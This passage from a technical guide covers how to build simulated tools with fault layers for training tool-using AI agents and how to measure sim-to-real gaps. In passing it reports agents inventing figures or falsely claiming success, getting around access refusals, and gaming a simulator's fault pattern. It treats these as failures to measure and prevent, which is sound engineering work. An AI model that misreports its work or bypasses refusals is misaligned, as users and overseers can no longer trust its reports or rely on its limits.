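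| Respecting a refusal | "Staff only" | Use a public source, use an unprotected link or report the refusal | The link works but counts as a failure |

A feature is worth adding to a mock only if the assistant's response to it can affect the score. If a mock sometimes returns a timeout and the task then fails whatever the assistant does, every response to the timeout scores the same.

The table also shows how closely the text of a simulated response has to match the real one. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tested simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace application, against 50 recorded interactions, half of which had failed. A simulator built only from documentation returned generic error messages instead of the server's own codes. Exploring how the real tools behaved before building the simulator roughly tripled the similarity between its responses and the real ones. Small differences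 in wording rarely matter for a successful search, but replacing "Too many requests, retry after 30 seconds" with "Error" removes the information the assistant needs to choose between waiting and correcting its call.

### Counting failures in production logs

Production logs show how often each trigger occurs. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes gateway software that passes an organisation's tool calls to the right servers and records every completed and failed call. Operators can count errors by tool, server and type, which helps them distinguish brief network faults from defects in a particular tool.

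The developer also needs to know how failures cluster, including whether the next call after a timeout usually works. Logs won't contain this information if the current agent gives up after every timeout, because it never makes a second call. Repeating a sample of failed searches would provide it.

Error counts miss failures that carry no error message. In *EmailBench* (2026), a test of agents on office email tasks, only four of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 1,170 tool calls visibly failed, but the share of tasks it completed was much lower than the share of calls without a visible failure. According to the paper, successful calls can still return incomplete data or use the wrong filter. The test software also cut off results at 8,000 characters. Error counts can also be too high. An earlier analysis mistook an empty list of failures for an error and concluded that all of Sonnet's attempts to move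 emails in batches had failed.

*SilentProbe* gives an example from a commercial people-search service. A search for the seniority level "vp" at companies with 51 to 200 employees, which the service writes as "51,200", returned 28,417 people. Changing "vp" to "vice_president" returned none. Writing the range as "51-200" returned 160,884, the same number as leaving it out, because the service ignored the filter. All these calls returned a success code.

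In 94 attempts that ended with an empty result because the service didn't recognise a term, agents tried another value only 11 times and never recovered. They told the user that nothing existed in 41% of cases and invented a figure in 12%.

Common tool errors don't necessarily cause tasks to fail. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) examined agents that operated business software by writing commands. Successful and failed tasks had similar rates of tool errors, which suggests that the agents usually recovered from them and failed for other reasons. A developer who ranks a mock's features only by error count could spend time reproducing failures that the agent already handles.

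Failures may need to be more frequent in training than in production, since rare ones give the assistant little practice. Raising their rates is safe only if it doesn't change the best response. At the production rates used earlier, two timeouts in a row mean a 92% chance that the main search is down. If the developer doubles the rates of both brief timeouts and outages, the chance is still 86%. But raising only the brief timeouts, to 40% of calls, lowers the chance to 41%. The assistant then has much more reason to keep trying a search that, in production, is almost certainly down.

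### Estimating what each feature is worth

The loss from a missing behaviour is roughly

loss = share of tasks with the trigger × added chance of a bad outcome × cost of that outcome

where a cost of 1 is one failed task. If the main search is down in 10% of tasks and the archive could answer half of those, never using the archive costs 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.050.

In the earlier calculations, query-dependent results raise the success rate by 0.303 because they give the assistant a reason to reword its queries. Retrying after timeouts raises it by 0.059. Unlike the archive figure, both figures leave out main-search outages that last a whole task.

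The gains also depend on the order in which the assistant learns the behaviours. The next table assumes outages in 10% of tasks throughout. An assistant that can't retry goes to the archive after its first timeout, and one that can retry goes there only when the search is down.

| Behaviour | Gain if learned first | Gain if learned last |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a poor query | 0.238 | 0.273 |
| Using the archive | 0.095 | 0.050 |
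| Retrying after a timeout | 0.053 | 0.021 |

Rewording helps an assistant more when it can also retry, because a timeout no longer ends its search for better wording. Retrying and using the archive solve some of the same problems, so each helps less once the assistant can do the other. Retrying appeared slightly more useful than the archive in the earlier figures, but here the archive helps more in both columns. Rewording ranks first in every case, so a developer can safely start with it.

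These figures assume that the assistant lacks a behaviour until training builds it. If it already retries after 95% of timeouts, the remaining loss is about 0.003 instead of 0.059, and the substitute hardly needs to simulate timeouts. If training with clean tools then reduces the retry rate to 50%, the loss rises to about 0.031. The developer should therefore measure the behaviour before and after a short training run with clean tools, since a missing or weakened behaviour can justify adding the feature.

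A rare failure with grave consequences can outrank a common one. Suppose the archive refuses access in 0.5% of tasks and an untrained assistant gets around the refusal in 30% of those. If the organisation considers this as bad as 50 failed tasks, the loss is

0.005 × 0.3 × 50 = 0.075

That is more than the loss from never retrying or never using the archive. The weight of 50 is a judgement about harm that can't be determined from a log. A log may also not contain the failure. After 300 tasks without a refusal, the true refusal rate could still be 1%, since that rate produces no refusals in 300 tasks about 5% of the time.

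The last step is to compare the loss with the cost of modelling the feature. If the assistant handles 100,000 tasks a year and a correct answer is worth 50 cents, a loss of 0.050 comes to $2,500 a year. That justifies a few days of work on a simulated archive, but not a month. If ordinary code around the agent can retry failed searches, that may be cheaper than training the agent to retry them.

A simplified feature may even work better than a detailed one. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (2022) trained robots to navigate in two kinds of simulation. One modelled the physical forces on the robot, and the other moved the robot directly to where the command sent it. Policies from the simpler simulation transferred better, and one succeeded in all five reported runs on a real robot. The researchers suggest that policies learn to rely on errors in detailed physics, and that a faster simulation allows more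 practice. They recommend simpler simulation for tasks where the agent gives high-level commands, as the research assistant does when it searches. This supports simplifying how a timeout occurs, but not removing timeouts that the assistant has to handle.

### Checking for omissions

A list based on known failures will miss the ones nobody has noticed. Liu and colleagues divide the sim-to-real gap into four parts: observation, action, transition and reward. A developer can check the list against each part to look for omissions.

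Zhou and colleagues use the same division, and the last column shows roughly how much accuracy their 21 models lost to each kind of problem.

| Part | Question for the research assistant | Loss in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: what the agent reads | Do users misspell names or write in other languages? | Under 5 points |
| Action: what the agent can do | Do the two search tools have confusingly similar names? | 10 to 20 points |
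| Transition: what happens after a call | Can a search time out, return part of a page or change its format? | About 30 points |
| Reward: what counts as doing well | Do delays, fees and forbidden routes affect the score? | About 40 points |

To decide what to build first, a developer still has to multiply each loss by how often the problem occurs, because every test contained the problem it measured. The reward tests covered only misleading labels about a tool's cost or speed, not mistakes in the reward used for training.

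The low figure for observation comes from tests with typos and reworded text, but other changes in what the agent reads can do much more harm. Liu and colleagues describe agents that understand a request in Chinese or Hindi and choose the right tool, but fill in its parameters in the user's language when the service accepts only English. For one Qwen model, the error rate was 5.5% with English requests, 46.5% with Chinese requests and 32.0% with Igbo requests.

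The research assistant could have the same problem. If a Spanish-speaking user asks about the "faro" at Port Ellery, the assistant might put that word in the archive's subject field, which accepts only "lighthouse", and get an empty list. If the mock accepts either word, copying the user's term scores as well as translating it, whereas translating scores higher with the real archive. The mock should therefore also return an empty list for "faro". A developer whose logs contain only English requests would probably not have listed this behaviour.

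### Working without logs

A new agent has no production history, so the developer has to find other evidence, such as public bug reports. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* bases its mix of faults on 57,240 discussions about public tool servers, which a language model sorted by type and duration. Of the 13,824 failures the paper used, 71.2% gave an error message, 19.1% returned bad data without one, and 9.7% involved delays or missing responses.

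These figures are shares of reported problems, not estimates of how often calls fail. The researchers classed 91.3% of the failures as permanent and only 0.75% as transient, and they warn that bug reports over-represent persistent faults. Few people would report a timeout that cleared on the second attempt. The researchers treat the mix as a stress test, and in their experiments it lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. An assistant trained on this mix would rarely see a retry work and might learn to give up on a tool after one error.

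Bug reports are more useful as a checklist. In *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) sorted 833 confirmed faults into 27 kinds, including settings that a server accepts but doesn't apply. In a survey of 55 developers of such servers, respondents had encountered 20 of the 27 kinds on average, and every kind had been encountered by at least one respondent. The two projects share several researchers and drew on the same collection of public servers, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

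General failure statistics can mislead because they may not count tool failures. According to Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, about 5% of requests to AI models fail in production, and capacity limits cause nearly 60% of those failures. These figures cover requests to the model that runs an agent, not to its tools, so they don't help estimate how often a search will time out.

The documentation can show where silent errors are likely. In *SilentProbe*, tools rejected bad values in all 111 cases where the machine-readable description limited a parameter's values. Where only the prose description stated the limit, 44 of 61 bad values produced no error. But a simulator that generates its responses from the documentation won't reproduce these errors, because documentation doesn't mention that a service ignores a filter.

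Testing the real tool can be cheap. *SilentProbe* compared the results of a normal call, the same call with a valid filter added, and the same call with that filter slightly changed. The whole study, which included 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors, cost less than $8. Its researchers are affiliated with the company whose platform gave them access to those services, and they tested only inexpensive, read-only calls. A similar test of the assistant's searches would reveal a good deal about ranking, empty results, page limits and normal delays, but it probably wouldn't catch an outage that happens twice a year.

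When a frequency is unknown, the developer can calculate how high it would have to be to justify the work. Suppose the archive is worth adding only if it raises the success rate by more than 0.01. It can answer half the questions during an outage, so it meets that threshold if the main search is down in more than 2% of tasks. A developer who is confident that the true rate is between 5% and 15% can add the archive without a better estimate.

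### Choices for the research assistant

The substitute needs to reproduce some features only approximately. If the archive answered instantly, the assistant could consult it for every question without losing time. In production each lookup takes half a minute, which could use up half of a one-minute deadline. The substitute needs to reflect this difference in speed between the archive and the main search, but no plausible policy depends on whether the main search takes 1.1 or 1.4 seconds.

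The charge for each call can be a single number, but it should be proportional to the call's real cost. If a correct answer is worth a dollar and earns a reward of 1, a search that costs a cent should carry a charge of 0.01. A charge of 0.05 could discourage the agent from running a search to confirm its answer, even when that search is worthwhile in production.

A quota may not affect the assistant's choices. Suppose an organisation's assistants share a quota of 50,000 searches a day. One assistant making three or four searches has almost no effect on the total, and when the quota runs out, the assistant should respond as it would to an outage. If the service instead allowed five searches per task, the assistant would have to decide how to use them, so the developer would need to reproduce the limit.

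| Feature | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Result ranking | Reproduce | Better queries must find better pages, or repeating scores as well as rewording. The exact order of the other results doesn't matter. |
| Empty results | Reproduce | An empty list can mean that no page exists or that the query used the wrong term. The assistant has to check before telling the user that nothing exists. |
| Truncation and page limits | Simplify | Some answers must lie beyond the first extract, or opening a page never pays. One fixed cut-off is enough. |
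| Stale data | Reproduce | Some old pages must stay wrong when the assistant repeats the search, with a better source available. Otherwise checking a date only adds cost. |
| Latency | Simplify | Two typical delays and a deadline are enough to make the slower archive a real choice. |
| Quotas | Omit | The daily limit is shared, and running out calls for the same response as an outage. |
| Permissions | Reproduce | Refusals are rare, but getting around one could do more harm than many failed searches. |
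| Call costs | Simplify | A flat charge of about the right size covers searches. Paid scans need their own price. |

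## Building the substitute and checking what the agent learned

Once a developer knows which features the research assistant needs, a good way to build the substitute is to combine a working search program with a separate layer that adds delays and failures. Recordings of the real tools are exact but can't answer a new query, so they are more useful for checking the search program. A language model can respond to any call but may invent a helpful answer to a bad call.

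An assistant can score well with the substitute without having learned to recover from failures. The developer also has to measure particular behaviours, such as rewriting a query after an empty result, and then test the assistant on the real tools.

### Recorded responses

Suppose the developer has saved the main search's response to every query that an earlier version of the assistant wrote. These recordings keep the real ranking, clutter and error messages, but the new version will write some queries that aren't in them. If each query has a 70% chance of being in the recordings, only about 34% (0.7³) of rollouts with three searches can run to the end. Training makes this worse because it changes how the assistant writes queries.

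The substitute has no good way to respond to a query that isn't in the recordings. Returning an error would teach the assistant to stick to the earlier version's wording. If the substitute returned the closest recorded response instead, a bad query and an improved one might get the same result, and then the assistant would gain nothing by rewriting the query.

### Programs with a database

A program can compute a response to a new query and keep track of what the agent has changed. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 1,000 such programs, which they call Agent World Model. For each one, the model generated a setting such as an online shop, listed tasks users might want done, and wrote a database and tools to support them. The programs average 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code, and cost about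 57 cents each to generate.

The researchers trained Qwen models on 526 of these programs. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same tasks and tools, but with GPT-5 writing the tool responses. They then tested the agents on MCP-Universe, which uses real servers for maps, financial data, web search and similar services. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks solved out of 179:

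| Model | Before training | Trained with GPT-5 as the tools | Trained with programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| 8B | 12 | 11 | 20 |
| 14B | 15 | 19 | 22 |

Only the 8-billion-parameter model shows a sizeable advantage for the programs. The other two differences are one task and three tasks.

The programs had a larger advantage on BFCLv3, a test of whether models make the right tool calls, but much of it seems to come from better grading. With a database, the training software can compare the records before and after an attempt. Agents trained with that information scored 64.50, 65.94 and 70.18 at the three sizes. When the grader could read only the transcript, they scored 51.92, 55.46 and 65.44, about the same as the agents trained with GPT-5's responses (55.52, 52.53 and 67.68). A program's main benefit may therefore be that it lets the grader check what the agent did.

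These programs give the agent little practice handling failures. The only faults are accidental bugs, which caused errors in about 4% of rollouts. An incorrectly formatted call ends the rollout immediately with a reward of −1, so the agent never gets to correct it. The tasks also assume that the user has already logged in, and Wang and colleagues note that training doesn't directly cover access restrictions.

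Careful programming can reproduce some less obvious problems. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated seller of computer parts with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. Some records are incomplete or have conflicting timestamps, and a search returns at most 10 results without indicating that there are more. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to find all of November's orders for a product. It received exactly 10, the earliest from 18 November, and accepted them as the full list. An agent can catch this kind of error by searching for earlier dates, so the simulation gives it a reason to check its results.

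The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 Corecraft tasks. Its success rate on other Corecraft tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. On Toolathlon, a benchmark that includes real Notion and email tools, it rose from 18.8% to 25.6%. But they didn't train a second agent on a simplified version of the company for comparison, so the results don't show how much the realistic details contributed. The tests also didn't measure recovery from outages.

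### Language models that write the responses

In Li and colleagues' system, Simia, a language model receives the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and an example conversation. If the agent makes a valid call and the example has no matching result, the model's instruction is to "Generate reasonable results". In a published example, the agent requests a customer's details, and the model invents an email address, a postal address and a date of birth.

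This saves the developer from filling a database, but it can hide the agent's mistakes. Suppose the research assistant misspells the town and searches for "Port Emery lighthouse". The real archive would return an empty list, while a language model might write a convincing history of a lighthouse that doesn't exist. The assistant would then get no practice at noticing the misspelling.

Simia did well on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks. After reinforcement learning with simulated responses, a 7-billion-parameter model completed 64.7% of tasks involving two applications and 34.5% of those involving three. When trained in the benchmark's own environment instead, it completed 60.8% and 28.6%. Judging from the percentages, there were probably only about 50 tasks of each type, so the differences are two or three tasks. The test also used the benchmark's environment rather than production tools.

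The researchers suggest that more detailed error messages helped. For example, when the agent tried to schedule an event that overlapped with a lunch break, the simulator returned a message describing the conflict, whereas the original environment returned a short, fixed message. Detailed messages can make early learning easier, but an agent trained only on them gets less practice interpreting short ones.

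The evidence from real tools is stronger for GTM, a simulator with 1.5 billion parameters. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained it on descriptions and sample responses for more than 20,000 tools, then used it to train search agents. They tested those agents with Jina, a commercial search service. Their best score was 0.418, compared with 0.424 for an agent trained with Jina itself.

Each training step was 6.3 times faster with the simulator. The simulator responded only about twice as fast as Jina, so Jina's limit of 40 requests a minute probably explains much of the difference.

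The simulator received the correct answers during training, as *ZeroSearch*'s simulator did, so a vague query could still return the right answer. Bad calls, such as those with a missing parameter or a value of the wrong type, caused all the errors in the simulator's own training data. An agent trained with it would therefore learn little about timeouts.

The simulator did worse with a document-retrieval tool unlike any it had seen. An agent trained with the simulator reached a score of about 0.34 on the real tool after 40 steps, and then its score collapsed. An agent trained with the real tool reached about 0.40, and training with the simulator for 30 steps and then the real tool for 70 gave about 0.41. Ren and colleagues saw the collapse because they tested the agent with the real tool during training, and other developers should do the same.

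Adding fixed rules helps a language model reject some bad calls, but not all. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that agents use to rehearse a task before they call the real tools. Its rules caught every call with a structural error, such as a missing parameter. A language model then looked for calls with the right structure but the wrong meaning, such as "Apple Inc." where the tool expects the stock symbol AAPL. It caught only 63% to 71% of these, depending on the model, so the simulator could return plausible responses to the rest.

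### Checking a simulator against the real tool

A developer can measure these mistakes by sending the same calls to the simulator and the real tool. *MCP-Persona* did this with its simulated Lark tools. For each of the 50 recorded calls, the researchers reconstructed what the real account had contained at the time and loaded it into the simulator, so a missing user or calendar couldn't cause a mismatch.

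They tested a version based only on the documentation and another based on the real tools' responses to a large set of trial calls.

| | Documentation only | After trial calls |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, of 25 calls that really worked | 12 | 23 |
| Rejected, of 25 calls that really failed | 17 | 24 |
| Overall agreement | 58% | 94% |
| F1 score for accepted calls | 53.3 | 93.8 |

The version based on documentation rejected 13 good calls, often because of restrictions that the real tools don't have. An agent trained with it could learn to avoid calls that work. This version also accepted 8 bad calls, which would teach the agent that its mistakes were harmless. With only 50 calls, the better version's true agreement could be as low as about 84%, but it is still clearly more accurate than the version based on documentation.

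A developer could use the same approach for the archive search:

1. Set up the real tool with a test account that contains no private data.
2. Write several valid calls by hand, run them, and save each response along with what the account contained beforehand.
3. Have a language model turn them into bad calls by removing a required field, using the wrong type of value, exceeding a limit or combining parameters that contradict each other.
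4. Run the bad calls too, and keep those for which the tool correctly reports the problem.
5. Set aside some working and failed calls for the final check.
6. Write the program from the remaining calls, or have a language model write it.
7. Load the saved starting conditions, replay the calls from step 5, and compare the responses with the real ones.

This procedure covers only failures caused by the call itself. Timeouts and outages have to come from production logs or deliberate simulation. *MCP-Persona* is a benchmark and didn't train agents, so the check shows that the responses match the real ones but not that agents learn more from them.

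### A correct core with a separate fault layer

The substitute is easier to build and check if the code that finds the right result is separate from the code that makes calls fail. For the research assistant, the first part is a working search program with a collection of pages, an archive and a record of orders. If nothing has changed, the same query always returns the same pages.

The fault layer sits between the assistant and the core. It can delay a call, block it, cut off the result or lose the confirmation of a completed order. Before each task, the layer draws a schedule of faults, such as an outage of the main search that starts after two seconds and lasts until the task ends. The developer can adjust how often faults occur without changing the core.

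A log records what really happened and what the assistant received. It might look like this for one task:

| Clock | Call | What really happened | What the assistant received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Main search: "Ellery light" | Found five pages about the hotel | Five pages about the hotel |
| 2 s | Main search: "Port Ellery lighthouse engineer" | Blocked by the outage | "Request timed out" |
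| 12 s | The same search | Blocked by the outage | "Request timed out" |
| 22 s | Archive search | Found a harbour report from 1871 | The harbour report's title |
| 52 s | Order a scan of the report | Order completed, confirmation lost | "Request timed out" |
| 62 s | List orders | Found one order | One order |

The assistant must not see the log or any sign of its contents. If a simulated timeout has a label such as "injected fault", or takes one second when a real one takes ten, the assistant can learn to recognise the simulation instead of learning to handle timeouts.

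The core should receive only what the real tool would. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* argues that agents learn partly because the training environment has information they lack, such as the user's goal and the expected tool calls. This information is useful for grading, but the simulated tools' prompts also include the user's goal, which can let a vague query succeed.

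All rollouts in a GRPO group should usually follow the same schedule of outages. If the main search is down in four of eight rollouts and the assistant never tries the archive, the four with a working search get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, although the assistant behaved the same way in all eight. If the search is down in all eight and one rollout succeeds by trying the archive, that rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65, so training reinforces trying the archive.

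The developer can test the substitute with simple scripts before training. With the fault layer off, a script that has the right queries should complete every task. If it can't, the core has a bug. In a sample of 100 Agent World Model programs, a language model judged that bugs blocked 14% of tasks. With the fault layer on, the differences in score between scripts that search once, scripts that repeat the same query and scripts that adapt should be about as large as with the real tool.

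### When the agent learns the substitute's pattern

An agent can learn the rules of the fault layer instead of a general way to handle failures. For example, if the developer keeps tasks solvable by never letting a call fail more than twice in a row, the agent can learn that the third attempt always works.

At the production rates used earlier, a third call after two timeouts works only about 7% of the time. An assistant that always makes the third call would usually waste ten seconds when it should be using the archive.

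Including outages that last the whole task fixes most of this problem. If they occur in 10% of tasks and brief timeouts are still limited to two in a row, a third call after two timeouts works about 8% of the time, close to the real figure. *Bench2Robust* similarly limits random faults on one tool to two in a row and also includes tools that stay blocked.

The limit still leaves a pattern, because a third failure now proves there is an outage. The developer can remove this pattern by drawing a different limit for each task or letting brief failures continue at random. Recovery times need to vary too. If every rate limit clears after exactly 30 seconds, the assistant may learn to wait 30 seconds even when the wait time in the message is 60.

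Other patterns can be harder to notice. If only the main search fails, the assistant may assume that the archive never does. If every fault happens on the first call, it may stop reading errors carefully on later calls. It might also recognise only one error message, such as "Request timed out", and do nothing useful when another service returns "Gateway did not respond".

The developer can check for this by keeping some failures out of training. For example, they could train the assistant on timeouts and rate limits, then test it on server errors as well. A separate test could reword the error messages for failures the assistant has already seen. If the assistant recovers from 85% of timeouts with the training message and 50% with a new message, it has probably learned to respond to the wording more than to the timeout itself.

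The developer can also test the assistant by changing the limit to allow up to four brief failures in a row. If the assistant always switches to the archive after the third, even when the clock and the messages suggest that the main search is about to recover, it may have memorised the old limit.

### Measuring the behaviours

The log makes it possible to measure what the assistant does after each kind of failure. These five measures cover most of the behaviours that a perfect mock leaves untrained:

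| Behaviour | What to measure | How to avoid a misleading result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting after an empty result | How often the next query finds a page the assistant needs | Leave out questions for which no such page exists |
| Identical repeated calls | The share of calls that exactly repeat an earlier one | Count repeats after a timeout separately, since they may be sensible |
| Fallback use during an outage | How often the assistant uses the archive before the deadline | Also count how often it uses the archive unnecessarily |
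| False claims of success | The share of failed tasks that the assistant reports as complete | Use the log to decide which tasks failed |
| Overall effect of faults | Scores on the same tasks with and without faults | Start each pair of attempts from the same conditions |

The developer should take these measurements before training, after training with clean tools, and after training with faults, to distinguish a habit that never formed from one that training weakened.

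Comparing scores with and without faults helps separate recovery from general ability. Suppose one version of the assistant solves 150 of 200 tasks without faults and 120 with them, and a later version solves 170 without faults and 136 with them. Both solve 80% as many tasks with faults as without, so the later version probably does better with faults mainly because it is better at the tasks. The other measures can then show whether any particular habit changed.

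Using a language model to decide which attempts succeeded can distort these results. In a test of *Gecko*'s grader with simulated tool responses, it accepted 91.3% of successful attempts and 12.5% of failed ones. If an agent really succeeds 30% of the time, a grader with those error rates would report

0.3 × 0.913 + 0.7 × 0.125 = 36%

About a quarter of the attempts it accepted would be failures. In training, the agent would be rewarded for those failures, including some in which it falsely claimed to have finished.

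Each task also needs several attempts, because an agent may recover only some of the time. After Corecraft training, GLM 4.6 solved 25.6% of Toolathlon tasks in an average attempt. It solved 35.2% at least once in three attempts but only 17.6% all three times. The latter figure was 9.3% before training, so the model had become more reliable. Its average number of turns rose from 27.9 to 33.2. Mehta and colleagues interpret this as more checking and exploration, but the count alone isn't enough to confirm that.

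### A small trial with real tools

The last step is to test the assistant on the real search tools. Every tool in the trial should be read-only, so a mistake can't place an order or delete a record. Reading can still expose private data. Mehta and colleagues mention models that revealed customers' personal information through badly written queries, so the trial should also be limited to public pages or a test account.

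The assistant attempts each question twice, once with the substitute and once with the real tools. None of the questions should come from training, and the developer should confirm that both versions of the tools can provide the answer. The sim-to-real gap is then

G = b − c

where *b* is the share of questions the assistant answers correctly only with the substitute, and *c* is the share it answers correctly only with the real tools.

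Suppose the developer expects the assistant to answer 85% of questions with the substitute and 75% with the real tools. If *b* is 16% and *c* is 6%, the gap is 10 percentage points. To estimate it to within a margin *w*, with 95% confidence, the developer needs about

n = 1.96² × (b + c − (b − c)²) / w²

questions. For a margin of 5 points, that is

1.96² × (0.16 + 0.06 − 0.10²) / 0.05² = 323

A 10-point margin needs only 81 questions, enough to detect a very large gap but not to measure a modest one. Using the same questions for both tests saves work, because separate sets would need about 484 questions each for a 5-point margin.

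The developer won't know *b* and *c* in advance, but can estimate them roughly from a first batch of 50 questions. If 44% of questions came out differently with the two sets of tools, instead of 22%, the trial would need 661 questions for the same margin and gap. Some questions will come out differently by chance, since the assistant may not give the same answer twice even with the same tool.

The real searches for a trial of this size would cost about $9. This assumes three searches for each of 323 questions, or 969 in total, at the price *ZeroSearch* used for its cost estimate. Checking the answers and reading the transcripts will probably cost much more.

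The developer should spread the trial over several days. If all 323 attempts take place in one afternoon, an outage could affect most of them or none, and the result would be a poor guide to normal conditions. Even a longer trial may contain too few outages to measure how often the assistant uses the archive.

The developer can also place the fault layer in front of the real search tools and have it block some calls before they reach the service. The assistant then has to recover using real search results, and the developer can measure how well it recovers without waiting for an outage. These attempts need a separate score because the developer chose how often the faults occur.

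If the gap is large, the most useful transcripts are from the roughly 52 questions the assistant answered correctly only with the substitute. The assistant may have stopped after a real timeout, accepted an outdated page or used a query that only the substitute's search engine handled well. Each failure suggests a different change to the substitute. After making changes, the developer needs new questions for the next trial, or the substitute may become fitted to the old ones.

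Comparing two trained assistants takes a larger trial. Suppose one trained with a clean mock and the other with a mock that included faults, and on 20% of the questions one assistant is right and the other is wrong. The developer would need about 625 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in accuracy. This estimate doesn't account for differences between training runs, so the developer would also have to train several assistants with each version of the mock.
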